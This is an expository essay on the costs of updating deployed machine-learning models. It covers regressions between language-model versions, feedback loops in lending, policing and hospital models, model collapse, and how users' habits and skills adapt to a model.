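Echterhoff and colleagues' method trains a small add-on to the new model. Training pulls the add-on towards the new version where it already predicts the next piece of text correctly, and towards the old version elsewhere. The method reduced flips by about 40% on HellaSwag for the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It did little when the versions were far apart. One update of Microsoft's small Phi models raised accuracy on the same test from 32% to 70%, and there the method removed only about 5% of the flips. For another update, it slightly increased them.

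Both methods could reduce the work a correction creates for each dependent, but the developer has to decide what the new version should preserve. If the old version is faulty, making the new version resemble it may preserve the fault. Echterhoff and colleagues note that old biases could transfer to the new version, a risk they did not investigate.

Another option is to keep both versions and use the old one for the cases most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu tested signals for predicting those cases, such as the new version's confidence and how far the two versions' probabilities diverge. Across six updates of open models, confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures of divergence helped more often with harder mathematics and code. Someone would have to pay to run both versions, and these signals require access to a model's internals, which API customers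 don't have.

### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT‑4 and GPT‑3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, by giving both versions the same prompts. GPT‑4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT‑3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT‑4's answers that ran as given and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

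Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that GPT‑4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability, although many people had taken the first version of the study as proof that the model had got worse. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT‑4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in default answer appeared as a collapse in accuracy.

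The figures above come from Chen and colleagues' revised paper, which added 500 composites and still found a large fall in accuracy. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and so are easy to recognise. But the revised result doesn't establish a loss of capability either. The prompt told the model to think step by step. The March version did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version usually gave a bare answer of about four. Asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made practically no difference in June. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability.

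The programming result shows the difference between capability and behaviour most clearly. The June version tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of GPT‑4's programs passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version. The model had become better at programming, but a program that ran its answers directly would have failed most of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the owner of such a program would find little comfort in the model still having the capability.

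### Updates of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still show the pattern. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT‑5.4, GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol on 900 public test questions, asking each model every question 50 times. Repetition matters because a model's answers can vary between runs, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate had fallen by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. When they shuffled the version labels at random, the procedure found no changes.

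Every update made the model reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. From GPT‑5.4 to GPT‑5.5, average accuracy on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the model got reliably worse on 6% of the questions. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points, but the model got worse on 8.3% of the questions. These shares probably overstate what an ordinary customer would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong.

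The next update lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points under looser marking that ignores differences in surface formatting. Nearly all of the loss was in exact compliance, as with GPT‑4's code three years earlier. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but it would affect a program that requires an exact format.

Customers also rely on behaviour they never asked for. If a model happens to return short summaries, its customer has no reason to ask for short ones, and nothing in the prompt keeps them short when the default changes. This is similar to Hyrum's law, which holds that with enough users, someone will depend on every observable behaviour of a software interface. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates of GPT‑4o and Llama 3 against requirements that some prompts stated and others left out. Performance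 fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

A more detailed prompt does not always make a system less sensitive to a model change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. When version 3.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.8% of judgements got worse under a simple prompt and 11.5% under one that led the model through a detailed rubric. The study suggests that this is because a small change at any step of the rubric can alter the final judgement. Returning to an older version can also cause regressions. With the simple prompt, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced regressions of 6.7%, but going back lost 21.8% of the judgements that the newer version had got right.

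### What agents add

An agent's task can take many steps, and a model update can break any of them. Suppose a task takes ten steps and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, so the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time. If an update lowers each step's success rate to 98%, a developer looking at single answers would see a drop of one percentage point, but the whole task would succeed only about 82% of the time.

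To use a tool, the model must write a request in the exact format the controller expects. Chen and colleagues tested an agent built with LangChain, a popular software library. In one example, the March version of GPT‑4 found the right answer but did not lay it out as the library required, so the agent returned an error message. The agent's output exactly matched the correct answer 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. An update can evidently repair software that depends on a model as well as break it, but with both versions the agent's success depended on the model's formatting as well as its answers.

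Agents also store data that remains after the model is updated. If a faulty version wrote a false statement into an agent's memory, the corrected version may read it and act on it. Many agents search documents using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings from different models are generally not comparable, so changing the embedding model means processing every stored document again.

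Dependence is harder to see when another agent uses a model's output. An ordinary program often crashes if the format changes, and somebody investigates. An agent that reads plain language will usually accept a differently worded message and carry on, though it may make a different decision. If the second agent belongs to another company, the model's developer is unlikely to know it exists.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, estimated how much more work agents require by searching public code on GitHub for changes people made when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. The typical change added 6 lines of code for applications that only send prompts, 63 for agents and other applications that use tools, 155 for those that retrieve stored documents, and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model. Lines of code are a crude measure of effort, since a six-line change may follow a week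 of testing, but the differences are large.

In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that Kim's coders examined, the program had caught the error from the missing model and returned a harmless-looking result instead. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. This kind of error handling keeps a service running but delays detection of the failure.

### Pinned versions

A customer who pins a version avoids unannounced changes and can choose when to adapt. The developer can also correct a fault in the model behind a general name without breaking the programs of customers who pinned. But those customers still have the fault until they move to a newer version, so pinning may shorten the decision stage of intervention lag while lengthening the execution stage. Somebody also has to maintain every version still in use, a burden that Sculley and colleagues noted for frozen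 copies of any signal.

In Kim's data, the typical migration came 158 days after the provider announced the retirement and 39 days after the old model stopped working. After adjusting for false matches, he estimates that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown. Not all of these programs had visibly broken. Coders classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to working services, and some of the other programs were not in active use. People would presumably also move faster to escape a dangerous fault than to meet a routine deadline. Still, 94% of the changes involved editing source code, which indicates that most developers had written the model's name directly into their programs rather than in a settings file.

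Pinning a model version is temporary, because the provider can retire that version. It is also incomplete, because a customer can keep the model's name constant but not the computation behind it, which runs on machines the customer can't see (Soto Valero, 2026, *Your Model Is a Dependency*).

### Declared consumers

A model's owners can restrict who reads its output and require each user to register, so that they know whom to warn and whose programs to test before they change the model. Standard tools can list which programs call a function in ordinary code, but Sculley and colleagues found such tools much rarer for data, so engineers have to build and maintain the register themselves. Registration also delays people who want to use the model and have deadlines to meet.

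The provider of a commercial API has part of this register because every customer needs an account, but account records don't show where the output goes next or who maintains the program. Kim found that retirement notices can go to a contractor who set up the account, and several teams learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. He suggests putting the warning in the API's responses, where it would reach the running program. Customers may not know their own dependencies either. Soto Valero cites a 2026 survey of 26 systemically important banks in which fewer than half kept a central, tool-based inventory of their AI systems.

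### Paired regression tests

A paired test runs the old and new versions on the same cases and compares the results case by case, so it shows cases whose result has changed even when the average score has risen. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio uses such tests. Engineers run a set of tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for those that fail, and repeat until everything passes. They then run a wider set of tests on current work and add any new failures to the first set. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. This procedure reduced the time to a couple of weeks, which is still far longer than the day or so OpenAI needed to restore the old GPT‑4o.

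Good paired tests need many cases and many runs. In the example of 1,000 cases, a sample of 100 would contain about four flips and seven gains, too few to tell a good update from a bad one. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which testing each case once missed 42% of the cases that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. At Xu and Wu's 50 runs per question, comparing two versions on 500 cases takes 50,000 calls. Testers must also define what counts as a correct answer, and large drops are most likely on requirements nobody thought to state.

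Few teams in Kim's sample seem to test this way. Only 4.5% of the descriptions of their changes mention an evaluation or regression tests, although some teams may have tested without saying so. In 93% of the migrations he could match to code, developers just replaced the old model's name with a new one.

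## How feedback loops hide faults and slow repair

Testing a new version of a model against the old one requires cases whose correct answers don't depend on either. Such cases can become scarce once a model is in use. If a lender uses a model to reject an applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. If a hospital's model predicts a death and staff save the patient, the prediction looks wrong in the records. These are *feedback loops*, in which a model's outputs change the data people later use to train or judge it.

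A feedback loop can delay detection by making a faulty model look accurate. It can delay diagnosis because nobody can see what would have happened without the model. It can also prolong the fault's effects, because the next version learns from data that the faulty one altered.

### Direct and hidden loops

In a *direct* loop, a model influences which data it later learns from. A hiring model, for example, gets feedback only on the people the firm hired. Sculley and colleagues contrast this with a *hidden* loop, in which two systems influence each other through the world. Their example is a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews shown beside them. If engineers change the first system, users click differently on the reviews, and the second system learns from those clicks. The two systems can belong to different companies. When two investment firms use models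 to trade in one market, a bug in one model can affect how the other buys and sells.

The team that owns a model in a direct loop at least has records of the model's decisions. In a hidden loop, each team sees only its own system, and the other system's influence can look like an ordinary change in what users want. Undeclared consumers can also create hidden loops, because their outputs may end up in the model's later training data. Sculley and colleagues add that both direct and hidden loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, for instance because a team seldom updates its model.

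Language models can be in both direct and hidden feedback loops. OpenAI created a direct loop when it trained GPT‑4o on users' ratings of the model's own answers. A hidden loop forms when people publish text written by one company's model and another company collects it for training.

### Where repeated retraining ends up

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) shows when retraining works if the model itself causes the change. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

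Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the data that the world produces when the model with those parameters is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss $\ell$ (a measure of prediction error) on the data produced under the previous model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

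A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Whether retraining gets there depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The other two describe the loss: $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply it curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

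$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Without this condition, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates forever between predictions of 1 and 0. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers avoided every road it marked as busy.

A simple case shows how long convergence can take. Let $\theta$ be the percentage of borrowers in some group that a bank's model predicts will default. At the standard interest rate, $\mu$ per cent would default, and each predicted percentage point adds $\varepsilon$ points to the real figure through higher rates. If the bank retrains by minimising squared error, then

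$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t, \qquad \theta^* = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} - \theta^* = \varepsilon\,(\theta_t - \theta^*).$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, and the distance from the stable point $\theta^*$ shrinks by the factor $\varepsilon$ each cycle. With $\mu = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the stable prediction is 8%. Suppose a data error pushes the prediction up to 20%. The bank finds the error and deletes the bad records, but its borrowers have already been paying the higher rates. The next predictions are 14%, 11%, 9.5%, 8.75% and about 8.4%, so more than 95% of the error is gone after five cycles. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, removing 95% of the error takes 29 cycles, or nearly two and a half years of monthly retraining. During the recovery, every default on record is real, so a search for bad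 data would find nothing.

| $\varepsilon$ | Cycles until 95% of an error is gone | Share of the error visible in new data | Stable prediction if $\mu = 4\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 29 | 10% | 40% |

The third column shows why such an error is also hard to notice. If a prediction is 10 points above the stable point and $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, the outcomes rise to 9 points above the stable point, and the bank sees a gap of only one point between prediction and outcome. Someone who knew $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ could calculate the stable point and predict it immediately. But Perdomo and colleagues assume, realistically, that the distribution map is unknown, and the only way to learn it is to try different models and see how the data respond.

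Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining on data kept from several earlier deployments reaches a stable point in more cases, and can do so faster. For example, when outcomes move against the prediction, with $\varepsilon = -1.2$ in the formula above, ordinary retraining swings ever more widely, but averaging the data from the last two models makes it settle. In a self-reinforcing loop, however, plain averaging slows convergence. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, it raises the 29 cycles to about 43.

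### A stable model can be a bad one

At the stable point in the bank example, the model predicts that 8% of borrowers will default, and 8% do. Its predictions look perfect, even though half of the defaults happen only because of the interest rates the bank set from those predictions. Retraining would never correct this, because the bank judges the model by comparing its predictions with actual defaults, and the two already match.

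Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the *performative optimum*, the model with the lowest prediction error on the data it produces. They prove that the two are close when the loop is weak and the loss is well behaved, but this guarantee can fail when the loop is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest prediction error on the data it produces, and calls stability there "a vacuous guarantee of performance".

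Even the optimal model is optimal only at prediction. In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, the prediction influences how the coin lands, and the optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias because a more biased coin is easier to predict. A lender could likewise reduce its prediction error by making some people's defaults nearly certain. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that some methods that aim for stability may favour models whose data vary less, which can increase bias. It also describes a variant of retraining designed to protect underrepresented groups.

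### Predictive policing

Software that sends police to places where they have previously found crime is an example of a direct loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

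If two areas have the same crime rate, the share of police visits each receives settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls in the model's urn and early luck, so the system never detects that the rates are equal. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, it is mathematically certain that all visits will eventually go to the second, although such a small difference would justify an almost even split.

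Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past incident counts and estimates of drug use. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%. Crimes that residents report soften the effect because they enter the data regardless of where police patrol. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives a share of about 60%. This is fairly close to the correct share, but it assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. The feedback loop would remain strong for crimes that people seldom report.

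The fault hardly shows in the system's own figures. PredPol, the commercial program that Ensign and colleagues studied, forecasts where police will record incidents rather than where crimes occur. If every patrol goes to one area, every crime officers discover will be there, just as the program forecast. To notice the mistake, somebody would need information from the area officers no longer patrol.

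These results come from a model and simulations, so they don't show how much any real police force's patrols drifted. The model also ignores everything about a crime except that it happened. Its main lesson still seems sound, which is that an accuracy score means little if the system being scored decides where anyone checks.

### Harm that improves the score

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its measured performance improves. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing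 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding it from the patients it helps most.

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. When the hospital stops treating the fast-growing tumours, only 20 of the second group survive. A common score for such models, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though 20 more patients die within six months.

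Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk and doctors then treat them successfully, many of its predictions fail to come true and its accuracy score may fall. A hospital that withdraws models when their accuracy drops could withdraw a good one and keep a harmful one. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, its use has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for decisions.

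Their proofs cover a simple setting with a single yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In that setting, people can tell from a change in the score whether the model did harm, if they also know the earlier policy and whether the predicted outcome is good. A monitoring team that looks only at the score would lack the information needed to interpret it.

### Retraining clinical models

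Retraining is the obvious response when a clinical model loses accuracy. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a hospital retrains a model after acting on its predictions. They ran simulations on 130,000 intensive-care admissions from hospitals in New York and Boston, varying how closely staff followed the predictions and how well their treatments worked.

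The researchers set each model to catch 90% of the patients who would have the bad outcome, then measured its *specificity*, the share of the remaining patients for whom it correctly raises no alarm. After a single retraining, the specificity of a model that predicts deaths fell by between 9% and 39%. In a second scenario, the hospital used a model for acute kidney injury before training the one for deaths, whose specificity fell by between 8% and 15%. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%.

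This happens because the models work. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) quotes the study's explanation that preventing bad outcomes "disrupts the relationship" between how ill patients are on arrival and how they fare. The records now include very ill patients who survived because staff acted on a warning, so a new model trained on those records underestimates how dangerous the same signs are.

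The scenarios with two models are hidden loops, and they show how engineers can fail to find the cause of a fault. If a new model for predicting deaths performed poorly, its engineers would probably examine their own code and data. They would find nothing wrong, because the cause is a kidney model that may belong to another team. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. Their results depend on assumptions about how often staff follow a prediction and how much good that does, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The study also covers only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data.

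This problem can also arise outside hospitals. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission, and GPs could already see the third version when researchers built the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that GPs may have acted on the old scores, which could affect the data for the new model. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe two more public systems that later learn from data they have affected: one that selects Mexican households for social services, and one that predicts which HIV patients will drop out of care.

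De Unánue and Sobrino argue that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. That claim is too strong if some people remain outside the model's reach. They recommend comparing the model with the practice it replaced, which works only if somebody measured that practice before the launch. The comparison also gets weaker each year as patients and treatments change.

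### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Generative models, which produce text or images, can end up learning from their own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate an artificial dataset of the same size, trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, and repeated the process. With no original data kept, *perplexity*, which is lower when a model is better at predicting real text, worsened from 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

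Models trained on the output of earlier models can degrade, a process called *model collapse*, which starts with rare cases. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 items. A sample of 1,000 items has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample can't produce the phrase for its successor to learn. Losing a rare case barely changes an average score, so a developer could miss the early stages. By the time the average falls, the missing material may exist only in an archive, if anyone kept one.

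Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. Errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. In these models, replacing the data each time makes the error after 100 generations about 100 times that of the first. If the data accumulates instead, the $n$th generation adds only $1/n^2$ as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the initial error.

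This is strong evidence against the claim that collapse is inevitable, and Shumailov and colleagues' result with 10% of the original data kept also supports it. Keeping the original data matters more than the amount of data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the purely artificial dataset grow to the same size, the models still got worse, though more slowly. Even with accumulation, their image models slowly deteriorated and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that the final model still performs worse than one trained purely on real data. The other main remedy, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), is to add new real data regularly.

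A developer that keeps all its data to avoid model collapse also keeps what a faulty version wrote. After ten batches of equal size, one faulty batch still makes up a tenth of the data. The developer can remove it only with a record of which text came from which version, and nobody has such a record for text gathered from the web.

### Lock-in between people and language models

People's beliefs can also be part of a feedback loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult one language model while it learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the model's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The model then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on to everyone else.

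Let $N-1$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight the model gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the model's. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

the group becomes confident of a false answer with probability 1, even though everyone keeps making fresh observations of their own. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to exceed 0.1. The condition isn't automatically true for large groups, because people usually give each opinion less weight when there are more of them. A developer could weaken the loop by training less on users' preferences, at the price of a signal that may help it find faults.

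Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small model, GPT‑4.1 Nano, played people with opinions on four contested topics. The copies consulted an "authority" that could see all their opinions. On every topic, they converged on a view near one end of the range. This shows the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but the participants were language models told to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence about people.

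To study real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were and checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a newer model version. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety turned downward at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

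A new version might also change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. Less varied messages aren't necessarily less accurate, either. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users. If the loop is real, replacing the model would correct its answers at once, but its users could keep the old beliefs and teach them to the next version through their feedback.

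### Held-out groups, randomness and records

Measuring what a model has changed requires data that it didn't influence. Sculley and colleagues suggest isolating part of the data from the model or adding some randomness to its decisions. Data can be isolated by holding out a group of people about whom the model makes no decisions, so that their outcomes show what happens without it.

Patients in such a group can die because they were treated without the model. Suppose 5% of patients die without the model and 4% die with it. Detecting that difference reliably (an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level) takes about 3,700 held-out patients, even if the group treated with the model is very large. About 37 of the held-out patients would die who would have lived with the model's help. If the hospital holds out fewer patients each year but still wants the answer, those deaths are spread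 over more years. If the model turns out to be harmful, everybody else is also exposed to it for longer.

The held-out group is therefore easiest to justify at the start, when nobody knows whether the model helps, or when staff don't have time to act on every prediction. Once there is good evidence of benefit, withholding the model from seriously ill patients is hard to defend, even though later versions could still develop faults. A hospital could also randomise only borderline cases, where doctors disagree about treatment, but it would learn little about other patients. For film recommendations, a permanent held-out group does its members almost no harm.

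Held-out groups can also become contaminated. Doctors may apply what they learned from the model's warnings to held-out patients, which hides part of the model's effect. If doctors have instead lost practice working without the model, held-out patients fare worse than they once would have, and the model looks better than it is. Keeping a group free of a popular language model's influence is even harder, because people who don't use the model still read what its users write.

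Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid's recommendation that health systems track everyone affected by a model's predictions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports another recommendation from the same study, that developers simulate their plan for updating a model at each hospital before using it there. The simulation would rely on guesses about how staff will respond, but records from actual use could gradually replace those guesses.

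Ensign and colleagues show how to use patrol records to correct a feedback loop. If police visit one area on 90% of days and another on 10%, their method keeps 10% of the crimes discovered in the first and 90% of those in the second. The two areas then contribute data in proportion to their crime rates. In simulations, patrols moved towards the correct shares without any change to PredPol's internal workings. The method does require a record of how likely each visit was, and it assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate.

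Filtering can't recover data that nobody collected. If police never visit an area, or doctors treat every patient that a model flags, no adjustment of the records will reveal what would have happened otherwise. Records are therefore most useful when decisions include a little randomness, such as an occasional patrol that ignores the forecast. Record-keeping and randomness both take little effort to build in at launch. A team that adds them only after it suspects a fault must first wait for new data, which adds to the intervention lag.

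## How users adapt to a model and what a change costs them

When a developer corrects a model, its users keep the habits they formed around the old version. They may have learned which of its answers to distrust, lost practice at the task it does for them, or become attached to it. Habits of distrust mainly prolong a fault's effects after it is corrected, because people need time to learn where the new version goes wrong. Lost skill makes correction more disruptive, since switching the model off leaves people worse at the work than they were before they had it. Attachment mainly affects the decision stage, when users' protests can make a developer hesitate or reverse a change.

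### Learning where a system errs

In many workplaces, a person makes the final decision after seeing a system's recommendation. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how updates affect this arrangement. The two work well together if the person knows when the system tends to fail. An update that makes the system more accurate can still make the joint decisions worse, because the system may make new mistakes in cases where the person has learned to trust it.

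Suppose a diagnostic system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and all 100 errors are among the 200 patients over 80. A doctor has noticed this, so she diagnoses those patients herself and gets 180 of them right. She accepts the system's answers for everybody else, and together they are right 98% of the time. An update then raises the system's accuracy from 90% to 95%. It is now right about every patient over 80 but wrong about 50 of the younger ones. If the doctor keeps her old habits, she still makes 20 mistakes with the older patients and also accepts the 50 wrong answers, so joint accuracy falls to 93%. She could raise it to 95% by accepting every answer. To return to 98%, she would have to find a pattern in the new errors, if there is one.

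Negative flips harm software in much the same way, but engineers can run a program on thousands of old cases overnight, while the doctor has to learn about the new errors from her patients. If she sees 20 younger patients a day, she encounters just over one new error daily, but she can recognise it only when the true diagnosis emerges, perhaps months later.

Bansal and colleagues tested model updates in three high-stakes fields and found that standard training methods did not produce new versions compatible with users' experience of the old ones. They proposed penalising new errors during retraining. Yan and colleagues later took a similar approach to reduce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

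Users' habits can also delay the discovery of faults. A doctor who always ignores the system for patients over 80 has little reason to report its mistakes about them. The developer receives few complaints and may think the fault is minor, while a newly hired doctor who hasn't learned the habit accepts the wrong answers.

### Skill loss among colonoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examines whether using AI makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it.

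In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. A study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The lower rate was still associated with the introduction of AI after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

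If the AI caused the drop in detection, a centre that had to switch off a faulty system would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than it did before it had the system. Switching the system off at launch would not have caused this loss.

But the study is observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) argues that adjustment probably didn't remove all the differences between the two groups. She also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel. With more examinations to do, doctors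 may have looked less carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

The results with AI switched on strengthen these doubts. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no more than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already dropped. But a change in patients or hurried examinations would also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

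A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI system. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after, and the before and after rates did not differ significantly once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

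The trial followed the same doctors for longer than the Polish study, but it wasn't randomised either. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The system also didn't help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. A 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, whose team included developers of the AI system. That study found no decline over three years at a single centre.

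The evidence that colonoscopists lose skill within months is weak, and it may have little bearing on work that people hand over completely. The doctors in Poland and Norway still examined every patient themselves, whereas someone who lets a model write all their reports gets no practice at writing them.

### A model of delegation and skill

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, set out a mathematical model of what happens when people can hand over as much as they like. A person faces many similar tasks, does some alone and delegates the rest to an AI. Write $s$ for the person's skill and $a$ for the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and $p$ for the share of tasks delegated. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, while delegation grows whenever the AI does better than the person:

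$$\dot{s} = s(1-s)\big[(1-p)(1-s) - \Delta p s\big], \qquad \dot{p} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-s)^2 - (1-a)^2\big].$$

The dots mark rates of change, $\Delta$ sets how strongly skill decays, and $\kappa$ sets how fast people adjust their reliance. The squared terms are the errors of the person and the AI.

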